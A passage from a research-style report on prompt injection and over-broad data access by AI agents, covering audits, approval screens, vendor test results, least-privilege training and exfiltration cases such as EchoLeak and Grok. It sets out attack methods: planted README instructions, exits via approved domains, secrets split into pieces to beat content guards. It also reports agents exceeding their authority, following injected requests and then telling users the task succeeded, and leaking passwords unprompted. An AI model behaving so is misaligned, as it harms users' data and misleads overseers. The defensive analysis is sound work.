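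| Allow-list and argument limits, local reads exempt | 13.4% | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The full audit reduced attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also flagged 40% of harmless tasks. The allow-list provided most of the protection. The rules about order prevented few further attacks and nearly doubled the share of harmless tasks blocked. At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. Many of the false alarms were lookups. In one set of plans, 32 of the 73 flagged harmless calls only read the user's own data.

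Shavit then exempted such lookups. He sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand into 44 local reads, 24 tools that write or act outside, and one, `get_webpage`, that reads from an outside site. With local reads exempt, attack success at the harmful step stayed at 2.0%, and the full audit blocked fewer harmless tasks. Attack success at the first malicious call rose to 11.4%, because some attacks begin with a local read, such as searching the mailbox. The audit now allowed the search but caught the attempt to send the results.

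In Shavit's view, the best compromise also drops the rules about order. That version of the audit blocked 8.8% of harmless tasks, and 4.3% of attacks succeeded. It still flagged about a quarter of harmless tasks, so those calls would need a reviewer. Shavit tried a reasoning model in that role and withheld all tool results from it, which kept it from seeing planted text. The reviewer cleared 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones.

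The unchanged 2.0% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the exemption could hardly have changed it. The measure leaves out local reads, and a replayed log contains the same later calls whether or not the audit would have stopped an earlier read. Nearly every successful attack had to write something or contact the outside at some point, which gave the audit a chance to stop it. This finding is more informative, but it partly reflects AgentDojo's design, since its attackers mostly want the agent to do things like send messages or pay money.

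Among the tools that read data, `get_webpage` was the exception, because an agent can send data out in the address it requests. When Shavit exempted this tool too, attack success at the harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. A firm that adopted this approach would have to classify its own tools just as carefully, since one mistake could leave a way for data to get out.

AgentDojo's tool filter, a much simpler defence, did nearly as well by limiting the agent beforehand to the tools the task seemed to need. On the same 76 tasks, 6.5% of attacks succeeded against the filter, and the agent completed 69.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. Shavit does not claim that his audit is better. The filter was tested in live runs, where an agent that lacks one tool can finish the task with another. The audit was tested by replay, which counts a blocked task as a failure and so may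 understate the audit's usefulness. Replay also leaves out any other way a blocked agent might find to carry out the attack, which makes the audit look safer.

The filter's good result also depends on how predictable AgentDojo's tasks are. Ma and colleagues tested the same filter on AgentDyn, where agents discover what they need as they go, and no model completed more than about 15% of harmless tasks. Shavit's plans would probably work poorly on such tasks too, because they come from the request alone, though he did not test this.

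The security figures have other limits. No attacker adapted to the audit, and the logs come from a model that was easy to mislead by current standards. In Shavit's small live pilot, a newer model followed none of the planted instructions. He introduced the harmful-step measure after seeing how the exemption affected the original measure, though he reports both. He also works for Silverfort, a security vendor.

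### Asking a person before the agent sends

Software can ask the user to approve a doubtful message, but the protection depends on exactly what the user approves. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* distinguishes approving a tool from approving a single call to it. Suppose the purchasing manager approves the use of email so that the assistant can answer the supplier. Planted text could cause the assistant to use that approval first to send private data in a different message. If the manager instead approves a specific recipient and text, the software will let the assistant send only that message.

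Even an exact permission request can hide the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the request that the report contains data they said must not leave.

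The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They divided the volunteers among four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
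| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but people with the best screen still approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests. The difference between the last two screens may be due to chance. The software that traces where each file came from can also block actions automatically. In a separate test with one agent, this reduced the share of runs in which an unsafe action went through from 43.3% to 5.0%.

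The volunteers saw only 12 requests, half of them dangerous. In ordinary use, almost all requests are harmless and people stop looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. The company's paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

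This somewhat supports asking only about messages and other outward actions, since the purchasing manager would then see one request for the supplier's email instead of one for every file the assistant opens. However, the testers were reviewing coding commands, and even at the start of a session they missed most of the dangerous ones. An automated check that Anthropic sells as part of the product blocked 89% of the same commands, and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

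## The case for relying on the model's own judgement

Even when a system checks who will receive a reply, the model still decides what the reply says. Nobody can write rules in advance for everything a reply should leave out, but a good model can often judge this for itself. Supporters of relying on the model claim that training can teach it to ignore planted instructions and to read only what a task needs.

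When an agent relies on the model's own judgement, nobody has to label the firm's files, keep a register of approved addresses or write a policy for each kind of request. The agent can also change its plan when a task turns out differently than expected, which strict labels and fixed plans often prevent.

A better model could reduce the expected loss more than narrow reading does. In the invented example of a broad reader with open access, the assistant followed one in ten of the planted instructions it read, and the expected loss was £74.10 per task. If a better model followed one in a thousand, the loss would fall to £0.74. Narrow reading with the weaker model reduced the loss only to £2.50.

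### How well current models resist

Developers publish the results of their own injection tests in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, contains some of the best results so far. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model worked in a web browser. The security firm Gray Swan ran a more general test that gave attackers up to 15 attempts. They succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two other Anthropic models, were 2.6% and 2.8%.

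Some tests also let the attacker adapt. Digital Applied (2026), citing the Fable 5 card, reports a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. All these figures are for Anthropic's models, and Anthropic announced newer models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Some of the lowest rates reflect other defences as well as the model. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, said that attacks fell to about zero when the company combined a well-trained model, probes that detect injections, and Claude Code's auto mode. The 720 failed attempts that Willison reported also took place in auto mode. A firm that runs the same model without these extra layers should expect somewhat weaker protection.

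A newer model is not always more resistant to prompt injection. An outside review, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concludes that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking injections, and that the card puts this finding beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic points out that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both can be true, because a model may get better at resisting one kind of attack and worse at resisting another. A firm that relies on its model for protection would therefore have to retest it after every update.

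BACKDROP allows a comparison of models from different developers. Lia and Dipta tested 16 models, and the table shows the share of tasks that six of them completed in the clean version and with a single hazard added.

| Model | Clean version | With an injected instruction | With a known contact's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 93.7% | 45.6% |
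| Claude Opus 5 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 85.4% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 80.2% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.8% | 63.7% | 40.4% |

GPT-6 Astra completed almost exactly as many tasks with the injection as without it, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same developer, lost 18 points. Across all 16 models, Lia and Dipta found no detectable link between a model's success rate without injections and the share of that success it lost to them, so general capability alone does not seem to make a model resistant.

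The effect of an injection also depended on where it appeared. Averaged over runs, agents failed 3.6% of the tasks they would otherwise have completed when the injections were in emails, and 24.3% when they were in text messages. A model that has learned to resist injections in email may be less resistant to them elsewhere.

These figures measure resistance only indirectly, because an agent can finish its task and still follow the injected instructions. The injected text was also fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would rewrite it after seeing a model refuse.

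Shavit's live pilot had the same limit. To test his audit on a current agent instead of the 2024 logs, he ran GPT-5.2 on ten AgentDojo tasks with two planted requests each, using the same style of attack. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it. Shavit stopped there because his audit had no successful attacks to prevent.

Zero successes in 20 runs cannot establish that the true success rate is very low. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a rate of up to about 14%. The agent completed 60% of the tasks without an attack and 50% with one, a difference too small to mean much in so few runs. The pilot does show that results from 2024 models can badly overstate the danger of a well-known attack, but not how the same model would handle a less familiar one.

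### Instructions that look as though they belong

An attack is harder to refuse when the planted text resembles something the agent is supposed to follow. For example, an agent that sets up software has to follow the instructions in its README, the file that explains how to install and use it. A general rule to ignore instructions in documents would make that task impossible.

Kao and colleagues exploited this in the March 2026 experiments in which a commercial agent sent private files to an attacker in up to 85% of runs. They collected 500 real README files and varied the planted instruction's wording, location and requested action. The instruction was worded as a plain command, a helpful suggestion, a teamwork request or a company policy. It appeared in the README itself or in a document several links away. The requested action ranged from a specific computer command to an ordinary office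 task, such as emailing a file to a colleague.

The 85% is the highest rate the researchers measured on the deployed agent, not an average, but the results were consistent across five programming languages and three positions in the file. In a separate simulation, models from four families also complied with the planted instructions. The researchers tested 12 rule-based defences and six that used language models to spot the attack. None detected it reliably without raising too many false alarms on harmless files.

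This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero rates in recent system cards. The study predates Opus 5, so the newer models may simply be better. But the attacks also differ. Shavit used a standard AgentDojo message that has been public since 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train against it. Kao and colleagues wrote instructions that fitted the work the agent was already doing. Such instructions would probably work better, given the earlier finding that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds.

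BACKDROP supports the same conclusion. In every row of the table above, a request from somebody the user knew did far more damage than an injected instruction. Averaged over all 16 models, the agents lost 42.2% of the tasks they would otherwise have completed when they received such a request, and 9.7% when they received an injection. The loss was greater for models that completed more of the clean tasks.

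The agents acted on these requests about as often when money or a password was involved as when the change was easy to reverse. In about half of the runs where an agent read such a message, it complied and told the user the task had succeeded. Few agents stopped to say that the message conflicted with the user's request. These contacts asked for changes to the task, though, not for files.

### Why a low success rate may not be enough

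An attacker who fails can send another message. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$, the same formula as for the chance of meeting planted text. The table applies this formula to three invented success rates.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
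| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so a stranger who wants the firm's payroll data could easily make a thousand attempts. If each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one would more likely than not succeed.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and tests on older models show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's finding that single attempts at strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. VentureBeat reports that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded in a similar test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

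| Model | Attempts | Success rate in the test | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The formula overstates the danger after many attempts, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, so further attempts achieve little once the attacker has succeeded in the easy ones. Even so, Opus 4.5 stopped 95% of single attempts but failed in most cases after a hundred. Extra safeguards reduced the final attack success rate for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, but in a restricted coding environment it stopped all 200 attempts without any safeguards. A rate measured in one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate in another.

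For Opus 5, the formula can at least give an upper limit. If some targets are easier than others, but the chance of success against each target stays the same across attempts, the true rate after many attempts will be lower than the formula predicts. Given Gray Swan's 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, attackers would succeed in at most 18% of cases after 150 attempts and 87% after 1,500. An attacker who learned from each failure could exceed these limits.

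The wording of a test result matters because of the same arithmetic. If the 0.41% for Fable 5 is the share of single attempts that succeeded, at least one of 200 attempts could succeed in as many as 56% of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is extremely resistant to prompt injection.

Attackers can also spread their attempts over many targets. If a message works once in a thousand times, sending it to 10,000 assistants would succeed about ten times, and the attacker may not care which ten firms lose their data. Many of those assistants would run on the same model, so wording that worked on one might work on a large share of the others.

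Over-broad reading makes it easier for an attacker to retry. If a stranger has sent the purchasing manager ten hostile emails, an assistant that opens only the supplier's message reads none of them, while one that searches the whole mailbox for background could read all ten in one task. The firm could block a sender after a failed attack, but it may not notice the attack if the agent ignores the injection without reporting it.

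### Training a model to use less access

The second claim is that a model can learn restraint. More capable models do not seem to learn it on their own. In PrivacyPeek, the agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more data they didn't need. *FORTIS*, a 2026 benchmark, found that ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, substantially exceeded the authority their tasks required. If agents read too much because developers reward only finished tasks, a different reward might change the habit.

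Tu and Tu (August 2026) tried this in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. The model worked through a command line and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. The researchers wrote 1,500 training tasks, including some that used secrets or planted instructions as bait.

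For each task they set a limit on the authority it required, which works like a minimum scope for actions as well as data. The limit has six dimensions: changing data, running programs, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area, and leaving lasting changes. If $\mathbf{z}_\tau$ is the highest level the agent reached on each dimension during a run, and $\mathbf{z}_{req}$ the level the task required, the excess is

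$$\Delta = \max(\mathbf{z}_\tau - \mathbf{z}_{req}, \mathbf{0})$$

with the maximum taken separately for each dimension. Using less authority than the limit on one dimension therefore cannot make up for exceeding it on another. If a user asks the agent to read a bug report and suggest a fix, for example, reading the report is within the limit, but editing the code is excess. A program outside the model checked every action both before and after it ran. It counted attempts that it blocked, because a blocked attempt still shows what the model tried to do.

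The model received a single reward for each run:

$$R = 0.60S + 0.20E + 0.10H - 0.20P - 0.05U - 0.75B - 0.05F_u - 0.12F_r$$

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $S$ | Whether the agent completed the task |
| $E$ | Whether it gathered enough evidence for its answer |
| $H$ | Whether it correctly handed a problem to a person |
| $P$ | Excess authority, with extra weight for secrets |
| $U$ | Unnecessary or repeated actions |
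| $B$ | How serious any blocked actions were |
| $F_u$ | Malformed or unsupported actions |
| $F_r$ | Forbidden reads |

The agent made eight attempts at each task, and training made the attempts that earned higher rewards more likely. The reward came from fixed rules, so the agent could not raise its score by persuading another model that it had behaved well.

The weights still favour finishing the task. The penalty for a forbidden read alone is 0.12, while the penalty for failing the task is 0.60. If no other term changed, an agent could therefore gain on average by opening a forbidden file that the task probably did not require. The excess-authority term adds to the penalty for many such reads, but a developer who cared mainly about privacy might choose a much larger penalty. Tu and Tu set the weights by hand and did not test substantially different ones.

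The result was tested on 500 new tasks, each run several times, for a total of 2,896 runs. The main measure, safe success, requires the agent to complete the task with enough evidence, make only the permitted changes and never exceed its authority. An agent therefore can't score well by refusing to act.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 64.36% | 98.48% |
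| Runs with an excess-authority event | 4.56% | 0.79% |

Safe success rose by 34 points, mostly because the trained model completed more runs. The excess-authority events occurred in runs that otherwise succeeded, so the original model completed about 69% of runs, counting those with excess. The trained model completed 99.27%, which accounts for about 30 of the 34 points. The drop in excess accounts for the other four. The trained model also showed more restraint, with excess falling from 6.6% to 0.8% of completed runs.

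On 200 test tasks of kinds that did not appear in training, the original model went after a planted lure 79 times and attempted 52 forbidden reads, while the trained model did neither. On a set of 206 tasks, the trained model's safe success stayed at 97.63% when the researchers removed the instructions about least privilege from its prompt, and was 97.39% with a one-line prompt. A trained habit may therefore be less fragile than the privacy instructions tested in PrivacyPeek, at least in surroundings that the model was trained in.

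The headline figures come from the best of three training runs, each started from a different random seed. On the 206-task set, the runs reached safe success rates of 85.98%, 97.63% and 86.29%, compared with 61.65% for the original model. Tu and Tu chose the 97.63% run for the full 500-task test. Because the 500 tasks include those 206, the final result may be slightly better than it would be on new tasks. In the other two runs, the model sometimes sent malformed requests to unfamiliar services. The researchers think that showing it worked examples first would make training more stable.

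### Does the restraint carry over to other work?

The trained model improved much less on tests designed by other researchers. In FORTIS, it chose an action with too much authority in 40.72% of comparable cases, against 43.28% before training. ToolPrivBench tests whether an agent turns to a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. The model did so in 45.0% of cases, against 45.2% before training, a difference that could easily be chance. Training did not harm its general ability to choose tools, as its score on a separate test of that skill rose from 81.9% to 83.6%.

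The trained model still showed some restraint on the unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers added a prompt about using as little privilege as possible, the rate at which it used too much privilege on ToolPrivBench fell to 37.9%, while the original model's rate fell only to 41.2%. They then trained the model on another 400 tasks, half of them in the style of ToolPrivBench, and its rate dropped to 38.05% without the prompt and 26.65% with it. More varied training helps, but even with the prompt and practice on similar tasks, the model used too much privilege in over a quarter of cases.

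A model trained to be careful with code and databases might still open too many files when answering a supplier for the purchasing manager. Developers would need training tasks that resemble office work, and somebody would have to decide how much access each task requires. Tu and Tu used only synthetic tasks and trained only one small model. Larger models might learn from the same tasks to limit their access in more kinds of work, or they might find more ways around the penalties.

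Tu and Tu argue that permission checks need help from the model's training. Anthropic found that the automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of a small set of overeager actions, and an outside stress test found that it missed as many as 81%. In that test, more than a third of the agent's actions fell outside what the check examined. An agent that attempts fewer unnecessary actions gives such a check fewer chances to fail. But training cannot guarantee that the agent will never attempt one, so Tu and Tu recommend keeping the trained model behind permission checks and inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what its actions can affect.

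## Does unneeded data do harm when the exits are guarded?

If a firm could close every exit through which data might reach attackers, the amount its agent read would matter little for theft by prompt injection. Shavit's results are consistent with this, since no more attacks reached their harmful step when lookups of the user's own data were ignored.

If a guard is very good but not perfect, broad reading still increases the expected loss. In the invented example with closed access, half of the attempts to send data out succeeded, and the expected loss per task was £24.70 for the broad reader and £0.005 for the narrow one. If a guard let through only one attempt in a hundred, both losses would fall by a factor of 50, to about 49p and 0.01p. Over 10,000 tasks, the broad reader would still cost the firm about £4,900 and the narrow one about £1.

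How much unneeded data matters therefore depends on how nearly firms can close the exits in practice. Attacks on real products give some idea.

### Attacks on four products

| Product | What it could read | Did the task need the data at risk? | Exit | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, June 2025) | Mail, files, internal sites and chats | Only some of it | An image request through an approved Microsoft address | Patched by May 2025 |
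| GitHub's MCP server (May 2025) | Public issues and private repositories | Not for work on a public project | A pull request | None reported |
| Atlassian Rovo (August 2026) | Tickets, documents and connected services | The tickets, but probably not the documents | A tool that opens web addresses | No fix when the report came out |
| Grok (August 2026) | The user's chats | No | A request to the attacker's web address | No fix by 19 August |

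*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs could take data from Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, by sending the victim one email. Its instructions were worded as if for a human colleague, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through. The email also covered many office topics, such as staff leave, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Somebody asking about the firm's leave policy rarely needs an outsider's email, so a narrower search would probably have kept the hostile text out.

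Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the attack could take anything else in the context, including earlier parts of the conversation. To keep data from leaving, Microsoft let the user's browser load images only from a list of approved domains, most of them its own. But the researchers found two Microsoft services on that list that would forward requests to an outside server. One worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, while the other required no action from the victim.

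Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its patch in May. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the problem and that customers didn't need to act. Ravia does not say which part of the attack the patch blocked.

Willison used GitHub's MCP server, a connector, as an example of one tool with all three parts of the lethal trifecta. In his example, the data left through a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. An agent that handles issues in a public project doesn't need to open private repositories, but this connector could open them. The exit is hard to guard because many people use the connector to create pull requests, and the data goes to GitHub, which the user already trusts. Restricting the agent to one repository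 would have protected the others without anyone having to recognise a bad pull request. Willison does not say what GitHub changed.

Atlassian's Rovo agent works across the company's workplace products, including Jira, which holds work tickets, and Confluence, which holds documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which a user uploaded a guide containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. Rovo searched both products, then put tickets and documents into a web address on the attacker's site and opened it. To organise the tickets, Rovo probably didn't need the documents. PromptArmor does not say whether Rovo would have searched Confluence without the hidden instructions.

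An administrator can switch off Rovo's web search for a whole organisation, but the attack still worked because that setting did not disable the tool for opening web addresses. Rovo also displayed images in its answers, which gave attackers a second possible way to send data out. PromptArmor reported the attack to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number, but sent nothing further in more than two months.

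The Grok attack is the clearest case of a leak of unneeded data. In Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), a user asks xAI's assistant to summarise a web page. The page contains instructions, encrypted to get past safety filters, that make Grok send the user's chat data to an outside address. Grok needs none of that data to summarise the page. Adversa AI told xAI about the attack in June and could still reproduce it on 19 August.

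### Demonstrations and thefts

Researchers carried out the attacks in all four cases to show that they were possible. The companies behind the EchoLeak, Rovo and Grok reports also sell protection for AI systems, so they benefit when such flaws get attention. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The cases are therefore good evidence that exits were open, but not of how often criminals use them.

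But Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the 29 million secret problem* describes a real attack from August 2025, in which criminals published malicious versions of Nx, a programming package downloaded about four million times a week. The malware used coding agents already installed on victims' computers to look for passwords and keys.

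The Nx attackers got in through a software package rather than through text that an agent read, so the attack was not prompt injection. But they exploited the agents' wide access to files. Guarding the agents' exits would probably not have helped, because malware running on a computer can send data out by itself. Keeping secrets out of the agents' reach might have made those secrets harder to find.

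### Closing one exit at a time

Willison observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that he has recorded, usually by closing the exit. This supports guarding exits, because vendors could stop the theft without making their models immune to planted instructions or working out which data each task required.

However, the same products appear repeatedly. Willison lists 14 cases from April 2023 to February 2025, with separate entries for ChatGPT, its plugins and its browsing agent Operator. The list includes Microsoft Copilot in August 2024, ten months before the EchoLeak report, and Grok in December 2024, twenty months before Adversa AI's report. In August 2026, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentioned another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which made the assistant send out a password.

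Each fix closes one route, but vendors keep adding tools that can open others. In October, Adversa AI adapted its Grok technique to GitHub's command-line coding agent. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the user asked the agent to read one web page, and 28 seconds later a file of production passwords and keys reached the attacker's server. One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, and two others refused. GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability.

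Willison's list cannot show how often exit guards fail, because a vendor that closed every exit in advance would never appear on it. A second entry for a product also does not prove that the first fix failed, since the product may have gained new features in between.

Fixes also take time. Microsoft took about four months to patch EchoLeak, and the flaws in Rovo and Grok stayed open for at least two months. Until a patch arrives, a firm using the product depends on attackers not finding the flaw, on the model not following injected instructions, and on the assistant having access to little data. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the EchoLeak attack. But attackers would have had less data to take if Copilot had been able to open fewer files.

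### Private data inside a permitted message

A guard that checks only the recipient cannot protect private data in a message to an approved address. PrivacyPeek's probe found that agents often reveal what they have read when asked directly, so a dishonest supplier could ask the purchasing manager's assistant what rival firms had quoted. Only an assistant that had never read the quotations and could not open them would be certain not to reveal them.

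Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports a test by Cyberhaven in which agents had permission to publish information outside the firm. The agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated tasks. A check on destinations would not have stopped them, because they were publishing where they were allowed to. But Cyberhaven sells data protection and built the simulations itself, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary office work.

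*AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) also reports real leaks of this kind, in which a company called Glow found more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had put in public repositories. Some showed customer records or unreleased features. The agents may well have needed the screenshots for their work, so narrower reading would not necessarily have prevented the leak.

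### Data kept for a later task

Data that one task needs may be unneeded in the next. Suppose the purchasing manager asks the assistant about a payroll problem in the morning and about the supplier's invoice in the afternoon, in the same conversation. The payroll is still in the context when the assistant reads the supplier's message, even though the assistant read only what each task needed. The EchoLeak and Grok attacks could both take data from earlier in a user's chats. The exit guard has to protect such data for as long as the product keeps it.

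Stored data can also leave without the agent sending anything. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent saved approved commands, including any passwords in them, in a settings file. Some developers published this file when they put their projects on GitHub. The security firm Apiiro found 2,539 exposed credentials in 1,994 public repositories.

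A password can end up in such a command because the developer supplied it or the agent read it in a file, so over-broad reading may explain some of these leaks but not others. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro also found secrets in transcripts of agents' chats. A transcript can include anything the agent read, whether or not the task required it. If a developer uploads one weeks later, a check on the agent's own messages will not catch the upload.

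### Requests the user never sees

In each of 480 runs in the February 2026 *Silent Egress* experiments, researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page while its context held a secret that the summary did not require. The page contained instructions to send the secret to an outside server. The agent usually contacted that server, and the user almost always saw an ordinary summary.

The researchers then tested several defences, with 30 runs for each. The table shows how often a request reached the attacker's server.

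| Defence | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| An instruction to ignore commands in web pages | 66.7% |
| Labels marking the page as untrusted | 100% |
| Both the instruction and the labels | 56.7% |
| A list of permitted domains | 0% |

With the list of permitted domains, the agent still tried to send data in every run, but the software blocked every request. The unneeded secret was in the context throughout but never got out, as supporters of guarding exits would predict.

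However, this was an easy test of the list because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that obviously did not belong on it. They warn that real attackers could go through a compromised site or a trusted one that redirects visitors. The EchoLeak attack had already used a similar route through Microsoft's own services.

Guards that inspect the content of requests can also miss a secret sent in pieces. In half of the 480 runs, the planted text told the agent to send the secret in four pieces. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26.3% of those runs, compared with 96.7% when the agent sent the secret whole. Splitting the secret also made the attack less reliable, because the small model often failed to follow the longer instructions. A more capable model might follow them better.

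The researchers say they deliberately favoured the attacker. They put the secret where the model could see it, gave the agent minimal standing instructions and tested only one small model, Qwen2.5 7B. They also consider the attack's success rates a lower bound, because the planted text was simple and undisguised. That may be right for this model, but newer models refuse many simple injections, so their rates could be much lower.

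### Leaks with no attacker

Most agents also have to send their context to the company that runs the model, and a firm can close that exit only by running the model itself. Roleke, a blogger, planted realistic fake secrets in six software projects and recorded what coding agents sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. When asked to look around the code and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on each run. That request gave the agents a reason to open configuration files, so a narrower one might have led to fewer leaks.

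Sending a secret to a model provider can expose it to strangers. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, summarises a test by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing web addresses and credentials that it could trace. Third parties later opened some of the addresses and used some of the credentials. The newsletter doesn't give the number of services responsible, so the risk from any one provider is unclear. Checking the agent's emails and web requests would not prevent this kind of leak, but having the agent read less would reduce what the provider receives.

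*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. So it went through all of the computer's variables (stored settings that can include passwords) and leaked live passwords, with no attacker involved. The agents in the GapLeak tests behaved similarly when they lacked information that their tasks demanded.

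The story seems to come from the security company NordLayer, since TechRadar, which published it, tagged the article with NordLayer and its product AI Scout. The month before, Udinmwen's *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026) had covered the launch of AI Scout, which lets employers monitor the AI tools, prompts and agents their staff use. NordLayer has a commercial reason to publicise such incidents. One anecdote from a seller of monitoring software is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it is a plausible example of over-broad reading doing harm by itself.

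A defence against prompt injection would have had nothing to detect in that case. An exit guard might have helped if the assistant had tried to email the passwords or post them on a website. But a check on recipients would have missed passwords that appeared only in the assistant's answer or in the text it sent to the model provider.

### Varying what agents read and what they can send

To measure the harm unneeded data does when exits are well guarded, researchers would have to vary how much agents read and how exits are guarded independently, on the same tasks. Existing experiments do only part of this. Shavit replayed old logs, so the agents had read the same data whichever calls the audit checked. Alizadeh and colleagues never varied how much an agent read for a given task, and the *Silent Egress* agent had the secret in its context in every run.

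A suitable experiment would need three reading conditions, because an attacker can still make an agent that usually reads little fetch more data. Researchers would run each condition both with the exits open and with them guarded.

| Reading condition | With open exits | With guarded exits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can open only what the task needs | How much needed data leaks | Whether guards protect needed data |
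| The agent reads little but can open everything | How much an attacker can make it fetch | Whether guards stop the fetched data from leaving |
| The agent reads widely and can open everything | How much leaks with neither protection | Whether unneeded data still does harm |

The planted text should be in a record that the task requires. Every agent that does the task properly would then read it, so any difference in leaks would come from the other data each agent had read, not from the number of hostile texts it had read. A second round could put the planted text in unneeded records to measure the effect of exposure to hostile text separately.

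Let $L$ be the average value of the data that leaks per run. The harm that broad reading does despite the guards is

$$H = L_{\text{broad, guarded}} - L_{\text{narrow, guarded}}$$

where "narrow" means that the agent can open only what the task needs. If guarding the exits is enough, $H$ should be close to zero even when the same difference with open exits is large. If $H$ stays well above zero, firms have a reason to limit reading as well.

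The experiment would have to count private data that leaks into message bodies, web requests, stored files and the text sent to the model provider. The attackers should know how the guard works and be able to revise their text after each failure, and some should be recipients the guard permits, like the dishonest supplier. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the weakness of the *Silent Egress* test, in which the attacker used an address that the guard was certain to block.

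It would also need many runs. If researchers saw no leaks in $n$ independent runs, they could be 95% confident only that the true leak rate was below about $3/n$, which is 0.3% for 1,000 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

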